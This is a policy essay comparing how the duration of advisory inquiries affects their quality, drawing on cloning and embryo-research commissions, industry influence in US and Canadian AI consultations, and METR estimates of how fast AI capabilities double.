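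GAO wrote in 2025 that it had substantially closed the gaps that McCord's panel found, but it was reporting on itself to the committees that fund it. Its technology assessments also depend on those committees' continued support, because as of 2020 Congress had never authorized them in statute and had only directed GAO to do them in the reports that accompany annual spending bills. Congress had also never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it and reappointing its board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out.

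## Quality of findings: human cloning and embryo research

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite praise for its work, so whether an advisory body survives is poor evidence of how good its reports were. A fairer test is to compare a report with what happened in the years after it. Human cloning and embryo research suit this test because governments gave panels very different amounts of time to answer closely related questions.

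### Judging a report years later

Accuracy and candour are easier to judge in hindsight, because later science will have confirmed some of a report's facts, overturned others and shown which uncertainties mattered. Readers can also check how wide a range of people the authors heard from and whether they published that evidence.

A panel's handling of moral disagreement is harder to grade. The panel can argue for one side, negotiate a compromise, set out the rival positions or leave the disputed question alone. Any of these can be reasonable if readers can tell which one the panel did. ISED's summary of Canadian views on AI regulation handled disagreement badly, because its wording made opponents sound as if they agreed.

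The remaining check is whether the central recommendation lasted. This check is unreliable on its own, because a rule can survive for decades if nobody has a reason to break it.

| Body | Subject | Start | Report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock committee (UK) | Fertility treatment and embryo research | 1982 | 1984 | About two years |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission (US) | Cloning a child | 24 February 1997 | 9 June 1997 | 105 days |
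| President's Council on Bioethics (US) | Cloning for children and for research | Late November 2001 | 10 July 2002 | About seven and a half months |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (US) | Synthetic biology | 20 May 2010 | 16 December 2010 | 210 days |

Ministers or presidents appointed all four bodies, so the branch of government cannot explain the differences between their reports. Speed may explain some of the differences. But the bodies also differed in country, subject and membership, and four cases are too few to separate these influences fully.

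### Ninety days on cloning

On 23 February 1997 *The Observer* broke the news that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal. They had put the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed, a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer. The next day President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to review the legal and ethical issues. According to the White House, the commission's 18 members had been meeting on other subjects since October 1996, so it lost no time recruiting them, but it still finished 15 days late.

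The National Bioethics Advisory Commission requested papers and presentations from 20 scholars, including two rabbis, a Catholic priest, lawyers, philosophers and biologists. *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), its report, concluded that any attempt to create a child by cloning would expose the fetus and the child to unacceptable risks. The commission thought these risks might be enough to justify a ban even if people had a fundamental right to reproduce this way.

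Many people also feared that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of individuality, that parents would come to treat children as objects, and that cloning could lead to eugenics. The commissioners took these fears seriously but could not agree on how much weight to give them. They therefore asked Congress for a ban with a *sunset clause*, which would end the ban after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. A new report on the science and the ethics would inform that decision. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission wrote that "time is an ally" because it would allow for more data from animals and a fuller public debate.

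Clinton sent Congress a bill the same day. It provided for a review after five years and, according to *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), required the commission to report again after four and a half. No member of Congress introduced the bill that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (1998). In January 1998 news broke that Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, planned to clone a human, and members introduced six more bills. On 11 February an attempt to bring one of them before the Senate failed by 42 votes to 54. Congress has never enacted a federal ban.

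The campaign organisation RAFI, now the ETC Group, accused the commission of having "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" in its report by reducing them to medical safety. RAFI called the proposal a "placebo ban" that would expire just as commercial cloning became possible, and objected that companies could go on cloning human embryos in the laboratory.

Some Republicans in Congress disliked the expiry date for a different reason. Seachrist, who covered a House hearing that week for BioWorld, reported James Sensenbrenner's view that science changes but "our ethical and moral standards must remain constant". The dispute was about why cloning a child is wrong. An expiry date makes no sense if cloning is wrong in itself, but if it is wrong because it is dangerous, a permanent ban could remain in force after cloning became safe.

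The charge that the commission ignored ethics is unfair to the body of its report, where chapters on religion and ethics fill 48 of the 106 pages before the recommendations. The charge is fairer when applied to the recommendations, which needed only the argument from safety. David Cox, a geneticist on the commission, told the hearing that the members had not ducked anything. He said Americans agreed about cloning a human being but not about embryo research.

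The commissioners acknowledged that their work was incomplete and that the deadline had limited it. Their chairman, Harold Shapiro, wrote in his covering letter that they had heard from "as broad a cross-section of the community as time allowed". He added that they could not yet agree on all the ethical issues, and that most of the legal and moral questions needed far more public discussion.

Their central factual finding held up. Five years later, more than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals still failed, and many of the clones born alive were deformed or disabled. RAFI's forecast that cloning would be ready for the market when the ban expired was much less accurate.

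The commission's decision to leave out embryo research became a weakness. It left the subject out partly because a panel at the National Institutes of Health, the administration and Congress had all considered it recently, and it wrote that cloning embryos for research raised "no new issues". In 1998 researchers isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. This gave scientists a new reason to clone embryos, which might supply tissue that a patient's body would not reject. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a ban that covered cloned embryos as well as cloned children, but the Senate did not follow, and Congress remained stuck largely over embryo research.

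### Two years on embryos

Britain's Warnock committee addressed that question directly. After the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived in a laboratory dish, the government faced a technology that no country had comprehensively regulated. In 1982 ministers appointed sixteen people under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to consider in vitro fertilisation (IVF), surrogacy, egg and sperm donation, and embryo research.

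*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) reports that nearly 300 organisations and experts gave evidence, 21 of them orally, and that the public sent 695 letters and submissions. The committee therefore heard from many more people than the American commission did. But nobody ever published the evidence, and the committee did not explain how it weighed it. The American commission at least listed its speakers and the papers it commissioned.

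Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used files that the government released in 2016 to reconstruct how the committee settled on a limit. Members had agreed early on that when life begins was "a matter of belief as much as science". They asked instead how much protection an embryo should have. On 9 November 1983, at their twelfth monthly meeting, they spent the whole day on embryo research.

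The first paper the committee discussed was a count of letters. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The correspondents were self-selected, like the respondents to Canada's AI survey, and the committee did not treat the count as a vote.

Another paper listed three possible cut-off points: when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, at five or six days; when it finishes implanting, at 11 or 12 days; and 14 days. The committee's staff warned that such points were "somewhat arbitrary". People usually chose them according to how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them. The committee needed a reason based on the embryo's development.

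In their papers, the staff drew attention to the small group of cells in a very early embryo from which the fetus develops. These cells lie in a disc, which the staff called "the embryo proper", and most of the embryo's other cells go on to form the placenta and membranes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed drawing the line when the primitive streak appears in this disc, at about 14 days. The streak is the first sign of the body's layout and a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord. Until about then, one embryo can still split into twins or two can merge into one, so nobody can say that the dish contains exactly one future person. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) quotes McLaren as saying that if she had to choose the stage at which "I began being me", it would be this one.

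Warnock then insisted on a number of days. In an interview that Franklin (2020) quotes in *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, she explained that nobody could dispute a count of days, whereas scientists could always dispute a developmental marker by finding a more important one or arguing that a particular embryo was developing late.

A US government report had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, although it never became American law, according to the Baker Institute (2022). The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought 17 days might be appropriate, because the nervous system starts to develop at about that point. Over two years, the committee developed reasons for the 14-day limit and secured a majority of members willing to defend it.

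The majority was narrow, with seven of the sixteen members dissenting on embryo research. Three opposed all such research, and the other four objected to creating embryos specially for it. The report went to ministers with these dissents attached, so readers could see where members disagreed.

Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, since an embryo of 13 days differs very little from one of 15. They also complained that the committee had avoided the question of when an embryo becomes a person. The argument from twinning does not fully answer this complaint, because someone can accept that an early embryo is not yet a single individual and still believe that it deserves protection. Cavaliere replies that the committee was looking for rules that people with incompatible beliefs could live under, not a perfectly consistent moral theory. Warnock later regretted the report's language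 of respect for embryos, because "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink".

### How long the 14-day limit held

MPs were hostile at first, voting by 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped research on IVF embryos. It did not become law. Over the next five years, Hammond-Browning writes, scientists presented a united front while their religious opponents became divided, and in 1990 Parliament allowed research under licence.

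In the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, Parliament combined McLaren's marker, the primitive streak, with Warnock's 14-day limit. Nobody may keep or use an embryo after the streak appears, and the law treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after egg and sperm are mixed, not counting any time in storage. Parliament also created a licensing authority but kept for itself the power to change the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) explains that the clear boundary helped ministers during the debates, because they could tell anxious members that research on older embryos was not under consideration, and members could support the same limit for quite different reasons.

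The limit has been law for 36 years, but it restricted nobody until 2016 because scientists could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. Then teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days, and ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Calls to extend it began almost at once. The British regulator later backed 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended 30 days after a review that included a public dialogue.

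Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal that some things were off limits to scientists who could not do them anyway. She is right that the rule's survival before 2016 is weak evidence of its quality. Its survival in the ten years since is better evidence, because researchers have had the means and motive to go further while regulators and the public argued about the limit.

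The committee's staff had foreseen part of this when they warned that technology could overturn a cut-off point. Parliament was less successful with cloning. It banned replacing the nucleus of a cell *of an embryo*, but the method that produced Dolly replaces the nucleus of an egg. It also defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilisation, which cloning skips. A minister told the House of Lords that lawyers had advised the government in 1997 that the Act covered the new technique anyway (Hansard, the official record of debates, 2001). On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not.

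Parliament closed the gap 19 days after the judgment, when a law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman received Royal Assent on 4 December. Higher courts later restored the government's reading of the 1990 Act. The American commission had proposed a ban on much the same practice four years earlier, so the question was simple enough to settle quickly. British ministers did not also have to settle the argument about embryo research, because the 1990 Act had dealt with it.

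### Cloning again in 2002

The President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in November 2001, took up the moral questions that the 1997 commission had left open. Its chairman, Leon Kass, had been one of the 20 scholars who advised that commission. He did not plan to match Congress's timetable, and told Russo, in *US bioethics council meets*, that the members would not "try to follow a moving target".

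The extra months produced a stronger argument about safety. The 1997 commission had treated danger as a possibly temporary objection. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) replied that testing whether cloning was safe would require human experiments that themselves violated the ethics of research on human subjects. Better technique might therefore never remove the objection. This argument depends on how far animal results can reduce the risk of a first human attempt, and the council doubted that they could reduce it enough. If the argument is correct, a sunset clause based on safety had little purpose.

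The council also made the ethical case that its predecessor had postponed. It set out five concerns about cloning a child: the child's identity, the manufacture of children, eugenics, confused family relations, and effects on society at large. It concluded unanimously that cloning to produce a child was morally unacceptable as well as unsafe.

The members disagreed about cloning for research and wrote that they did not want to bury their differences "in search of a spurious consensus". Supporters and opponents each wrote their own case in the first person. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. The White House had asked the Senate to ban all human cloning, and Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that some conservatives were disappointed that the council had recommended only a partial ban. The council's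 departure from the White House position is some evidence that its members made up their own minds.

The council had about twice as long as the 1997 commission, but some of its greater depth came from working later. It could draw on the commission's report, another from the National Academy of Sciences, and five years of animal experiments. The extra time did not reduce its influence over the Senate, because by June 2002 no cloning bill was likely to reach the floor that year.

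### Synthetic biology in 210 days

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had put a laboratory-made genome into a bacterial cell. President Obama wrote to his bioethics commission the same day, asking it to put aside its other work and advise him within six months (Emory Magazine's *From Lab to Life*). The commission did not meet until July, seven weeks later, and reported on 16 December.

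In *New Directions* (2010), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded that the institute had not created life, and that the main risks, such as the accidental release of an engineered organism, lay in the medium and long term. The commission described itself as "ahead of the emerging science" and asked the government to review the risks regularly as the field developed. According to The Burrill Report's *Pondering Synthetic Biology's Future*, 58 environmental, agricultural and bioethics organisations complained that the report proposed no "real regulation or oversight".

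The members of the 2010 panel were candid about how little anyone could know so early, and continuing review was a sensible response. But a recommendation to continue review is hard to get wrong, so it is a poor test of the panel's judgement. The panel had twice as long as the 1997 commission and made a less definite proposal, probably more because of the subject than the time. The 1997 commission was dealing with one specific act that nearly everybody wanted to stop, while the 2010 panel was dealing with a broad field in which most of the dangers were still hypothetical.

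### What the extra time bought

Taking more time seems to have done little to improve accuracy. The fastest of the four bodies got its main fact right because the evidence on animal cloning was already clear enough and a few specialists could explain it. More time did not guarantee openness either, since the slowest body did not publish its evidence.

Time made the most difference to moral disagreement. The cloning commission had 105 days and based its recommendation on the one point on which everyone agreed. At the same pace, the Warnock committee would have reported after its third or fourth monthly meeting. It did not devote a day to embryo research until its twelfth, after surrogacy and sex selection had crowded the subject out of the eleventh. Between meetings, staff could write papers in response to members' worries, and McLaren could prepare one of her own. The British committee had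 so many other subjects that its members may not have spent many more hours on embryos than the Americans spent on cloning, but they had time between discussions to look for a line that most of them could accept.

More time does not always produce such a line. The 2002 council explained its disagreement over research cloning better than anyone had before, but it remained divided. Its majority recommended a moratorium, which was in effect a request for more time.

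The years after a report can also matter more than the months before it. Baroness Hooper told the House of Lords in 2007 that it was "right and proper" that the British process had taken almost ten years, and she attributed the law's survival to that preparation. Most of those years came after the Warnock committee had finished. The 1985 vote on Powell's bill suggests that ministers would probably have lost on embryo research if they had sent Parliament a bill on the day the committee's report appeared, as Clinton did when his commission reported.

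## Who is heard, and whether industry dominates

Between the Warnock report and the 1990 Act, British scientists successfully campaigned for embryo research. They had a stake, because a ban would have ended some of their work. But it would be odd to call the result capture, since they made their case in public and accepted licences and a 14-day limit. Critics are quicker to allege capture when AI companies get what they asked for, often with no evidence beyond that outcome.

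### Influence, regulatory capture and information capture

A group has *influence* if it affects a decision by any means. A charity that changes a minister's mind with a good argument has influence, and consultations exist partly to let that happen.

Regulatory capture is much narrower. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term only where policy is steered towards the industry's interests "consistently or repeatedly", and where the industry intended this and worked for it. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore define the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

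Most accusations of capture rest on agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes. In the book's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter warns that few studies have gone beyond this kind of correlation. A rule may match an industry's wishes because the public wants the same thing, or because officials had sound reasons to give weight to some characteristic of the firms. The book's main cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railways' new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged, so he advised "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter shows only what one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected to happen, though scholars have quoted it for decades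 as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where an industry has made regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. They suspect weak capture is common. They concede that they will miss some real cases by insisting on intent, but accept this because they think people diagnose capture far too often.

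Information capture is harder to spot, because an industry can shape what officials know by choosing which true facts to tell them. It is likely in AI, where companies know more about their own models than anyone else does. Regulators also struggle to hire specialists because private firms pay more, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Dickinson argues that the speed of change, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and hasty lawmaking all add to the danger.

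### What commenters put on paper

If companies were swamping American officials with technical material, some sign of it ought to appear in the written comments that agencies collect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information, and each of these had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments in total. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664.

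A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers tested it on comments they had annotated by hand, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented citations. Finally, they compared types of commenter using a statistical model that held comment length constant and allowed for differences between dockets and between organisations.

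Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. A university comment of the same length had 2.4 times as many, and one from a civil society organisation had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations had 1.7 times as many citations as the firms they represent, and more than three times as many to legal sources, so firms may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

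Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments *alone* are a route to information capture. That is a fair conclusion from the citations they studied, but they did not examine what commenters used each citation for. They also could not tell whether officials were swayed, since many of the requests never led to a regulation.

The method also misses two things. It compares comments at equal length, which leaves out volume, one of the ways information capture works. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. The method also misses information that nobody else has. An AI company that describes the results of its own unpublished tests cites nothing, yet officials may rely on that passage more than any other, even though it is the hardest to check.

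More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 organisations made 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. An official looking for one-sided evidence would therefore learn more from checking particular organisations than from suspecting a whole sector. Businesses do stand out in one way, since 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

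The research that Tran and colleagues review is divided on whether good evidence wins. Early studies of US rulemaking found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influenced final rules more than others did. Alexander Love then examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently to build a record that would stand up in court. *Failure to Capture*, a case study of a 2015 rule on railway tank cars, also concludes that businesses do not routinely control the process.

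### The consultation behind the US AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House science office published a request for information on 6 February and closed it on 15 March. NITRD, the federal research office that posted the responses, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

Individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions, about 93%, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP found that about 95% of these concerned copyright, and many dealt with the damage AI was doing to artists. More than 90% were very short. IFP then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 organisational submissions that seemed most likely to contain real proposals. The companies that build the most capable models concentrated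 on infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risk.

The White House published the plan on 23 July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the responses from organisations. The table shows that comparison alongside what individuals and some of the largest firms asked for.

| Request | Who asked for it | What the plan contains |
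|---|---|---|
| Protection for people whose work trains AI | Nearly all the individuals and numerous organisations | Nothing on copyright |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | No new privacy protections |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations, including some that favoured light regulation | No limits, only further work on standards and evaluation |
| More energy and data centres | Many organisations | Faster permits and weaker environmental rules |
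| AI education and retraining | Many organisations, including Amazon, Google and Carnegie Mellon University | New tasks for the education and labour departments |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI and venture capital firms | An instruction to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related federal money |
| Action against "woke AI" | A few organisations | A top priority, with its own executive order |

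The plan therefore gave individuals almost nothing on copyright, the one subject that nearly all of them had raised. Officials had some defence, since the respondents had selected themselves, around 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and the courts were already hearing copyright cases. But in his speech launching the plan, the president said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

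Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result using topic modelling, a computer method that groups words that tend to occur together. They found that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns, with those of individuals less represented. Topic modelling detects shared subjects but reveals little about shared positions, so a company that wants weaker export controls and a government that wants stronger ones would show up as discussing the same topic.

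Companies also disagreed with one another. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used language models to classify the rest. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of powerful models where there was evidence of critical national security risks, while OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Meta opposed export controls on model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a model), but Anthropic wanted controls on some. Microsoft and IBM backed voluntary standards, and venture capital firms resisted much of that too. The firms all wanted American leadership in AI and as few separate state laws as possible.

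The federal effort to override state AI laws is the best candidate for industry capture, since the order of events fits industry influence. In March, large firms asked for federal rules that would override state laws, and within a few months the White House was supporting a moratorium on those laws in the budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Three weeks later, the plan revived the idea as far as the executive could without Congress.

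It also fits an administration that already agreed with the industry. The January order had set the goal of American dominance in AI with few regulatory burdens before anyone submitted a comment. Two of the three officials who signed the plan, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former Scale AI executive Michael Kratsios, had come from the technology business. Voters had elected the president who appointed them. Carpenter and Moss's test requires a critic to show that the policy would have been different if the companies had stayed quiet, and the published comments are not enough to establish that. They do show that the consultation had little effect on the plan's direction, whichever way the respondents leaned.

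### Comments on open-weight models

A year earlier, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public whether the government should restrict *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, studied how the agency handled the responses. The NTIA asked 52 questions, took comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024 and received 326. Individuals sent 74% of them, firms 9% and trade associations 3%. Most people answered only one or two questions.

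Aaronson complains that nobody replied to the comments. By her account, the agency's July 2024 report barely referred to them, although she also writes that it reached its conclusions after reviewing them. She found one clear acknowledgement, in a speech that Alan Davidson, the head of the agency, gave six days before the deadline. He said the agency had already learned to ask how much risk open weights add beyond that from closed models and public information. When she tried to interview the staff, they agreed to a meeting and then cancelled it.

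Yet most commenters supported open models, and the agency decided not to restrict the weights for the time being. Aaronson measures whether officials explained what they did with the comments. It is reasonable to expect this of them, but a failure to explain is poor evidence that nobody read the comments.

The commenters were also a poor guide to public opinion. In a 2023 poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47% opposed it, so an agency that followed the comments would have gone against the larger group in the poll.

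*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares this exercise with two others. Australia received 510 submissions on "responsible AI" in 2023 and published 447, about 30% of which came from firms and trade associations. Colombia received only 73 responses, including 42 from academics, three from civil society organisations and about a quarter from the private sector. Businesses were a minority of respondents in all three countries, and officials in each made little effort to reach people who do not normally follow policy.

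Outsiders can count the written comments in a consultation, but they may not be able to learn who attended its meetings. Australian ministers also held three roundtables with 64 participants, and Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who they were. A company that attends such a meeting has little need to write a well-referenced submission, which may be one reason why business comments are so thin.

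### Hearings, closed forums and lobbying in Congress

Congressional hearings are public, so anyone can see who testifies. In 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of hearings on AI oversight. Of the nine witnesses at the first three, five came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia) and four were academics. None represented a trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation.

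A count of witnesses can show whose concerns senators were likely to hear, but not which policies those witnesses would push for. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Some critics saw this as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, the form of capture Stigler had in mind, in which established firms use regulation to keep others out. Less than two years later, OpenAI complained about bureaucracy in its response on the Action Plan.

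Party also affects what evidence Congress hears. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Furnas and others, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties relied on largely different research. Only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. A change of committee chair may alter the evidence a committee hears as much as a change in lobbying does.

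Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties then held nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The press and the public were excluded. The first forum brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk. Union, civil rights and AI ethics figures also took part, making the guest list broader than the hearings' witness lists. Private meetings can make people more candid, and the organisers published written statements from participants. But outsiders could not hear which claims went unchallenged, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to executives addressing senators in private.

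In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. In response, civil society groups argued in a "shadow report" that the process had favoured industry. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general law on AI.

The roadmap proposed generous funding and was vague about rules, which would have satisfied many companies. But this is weak evidence of capture, because the companies did not get the $32 billion and Congress often fails to legislate anyway. For example, it never banned cloning to produce a child, though almost none of its members defended the practice.

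Lobbying on AI grew while Congress deliberated. OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying disclosures, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. But ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, so lobbying would have grown whatever timetable the Senate had chosen.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions come up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's hold on academic research, and nine its management of information. Seven mentioned the companies' high status, and seven the media. The experts mainly worried that the United States would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

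The interviews record 17 people's impressions, so they cannot measure how strong any of these channels was, and they predate the change of administration in 2025. The emphasis on agenda-setting is still useful because studies of comments mostly miss it. Somebody decides what to leave out before an agency publishes its questions. Canada's ministry did not ask about copyright or job losses, and half of its task force came from business. The researchers recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the companies, and giving civil society better access to policymakers.

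### Do short deadlines or long inquiries favour industry?

The Canadian groups that boycotted the "national sprint" argued that short deadlines favour organised interests. But a long inquiry may give companies more chances to lobby, because they can afford to send somebody to every meeting. Both concerns sound plausible, and they would lead to opposite reforms.

Simple counts do not support the first claim. Individuals sent 93% of the responses to the 37-day consultation on the Action Plan, 83% of those to Canada's 31-day consultation, and 74% of those to the 36-day consultation on open weights. The Warnock committee sat for two years but heard from far fewer members of the public than the Action Plan or Canadian consultations did, although it took responses by post.

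The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. Individuals could comment before the deadline, but most sent comments that officials could easily set aside. Detailed proposals with sources take staff time, which small groups lack. The universities and civil society groups in Tran's study managed to produce them, and cited more sources than businesses did, but the study cannot include groups that gave up. Tran's model allows for differences between dockets but does not test whether a longer comment period changes who takes part, which would be the most direct check on the claim.

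The second claim has some support in the history of embryo research, where five years of campaigning helped the better-organised side. But delay can also help the less organised. The Canadian critics needed until the following March to run their own consultation, and the civil society groups that followed the Senate forums had five months after the last forum to prepare their reply.

Both claims also assume that a consultation is over when the comments close. In practice, most of the time comes afterwards.

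| Process | Time open for submissions | From closing to the result |
|---|---|---|
| US consultation on open-weight models, 2024 | 36 days | About four months |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 37 days | 130 days |
| Canada's AI strategy, 2025–26 | 31 days | 216 days |
| Senate AI forums, 2023–24 | 84 days, by invitation only | 161 days |

Comments on the Action Plan closed 130 days before its release, but a company with an office in Washington could keep asking for meetings. A short deadline restricts people who have no other way to be heard, but it does little to limit lobbying, which can continue until the decision. The three quick consultations therefore had both problems, giving the public little time to comment, as in the first claim, and lobbyists a long time to work, as in the second.

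Extending the comment period from one month to three would probably improve small groups' submissions but would not change the closed stage. Publishing a list of the officials' meetings would do more to address that, and need not delay the decision. Lobbyists can approach MPs on a select committee too, but critics can answer a company's published evidence before the committee reaches its conclusions. That advantage does not depend on the length of the inquiry. Critics of the Action Plan could not read what the companies had asked for until late April, about six weeks after comments closed.

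## How quickly findings go out of date

In the months between the close of comments and a decision, lobbyists can press their case and the technology can change. Parliament could take six years to act on the Warnock report because scientists could keep embryos alive for little longer in 1990 than in 1984. AI models improve much faster, so a government that consults about them needs to estimate roughly how much they will have changed by the time it publishes.

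### A simple measure

Suppose an inquiry lasts *T* months and some capability doubles every *d* months. Before the report appears, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

If an inquiry lasts one doubling time, the technology is twice as capable when the inquiry reports as it was when the inquiry began. After two doubling times it is four times as capable, and after three it is eight times.

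The best-known figures for *d* come from METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It indicates how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

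In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was about every seven months.

| Length of process | A process of about that length | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months | Growth if *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | The public stage of Canada's AI sprint | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
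| 180 days | The deadline for the US AI Action Plan | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 14 months | One of the shorter Office of Technology Assessment studies | 15 times | 4 times |
| Two years | The Warnock committee | 100 times | 11 times |

At either rate, very few findings go out of date in a month. The gap between the two estimates matters much more for long inquiries, because the formula compounds any error in *d*.

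*T* should include the time from report to law, because a report changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The growth factors for successive stages multiply. At the faster rate, models become about 120 times as capable by this measure during either a one-month consultation followed by a two-year bill or a two-year inquiry followed by a one-month bill. Cutting a consultation from three months to one reduces that growth by a factor of about 1.5, which is hardly worth the loss of evidence if the bill will then take years.

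When evidence-gathering ends can also matter more than when it begins. Canada published its strategy 216 days after its consultation closed, which was long enough for time horizons to grow about fourfold. A select committee that hears witnesses until a few weeks before it reports can be more up to date, even if it began a year earlier.

### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen. METR (2026) re-estimated its figures in January with a larger set of tasks and got 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. During a two-year inquiry, time horizons would grow nearly 50-fold at the 131-day rate and almost 300-fold at the 89-day rate.

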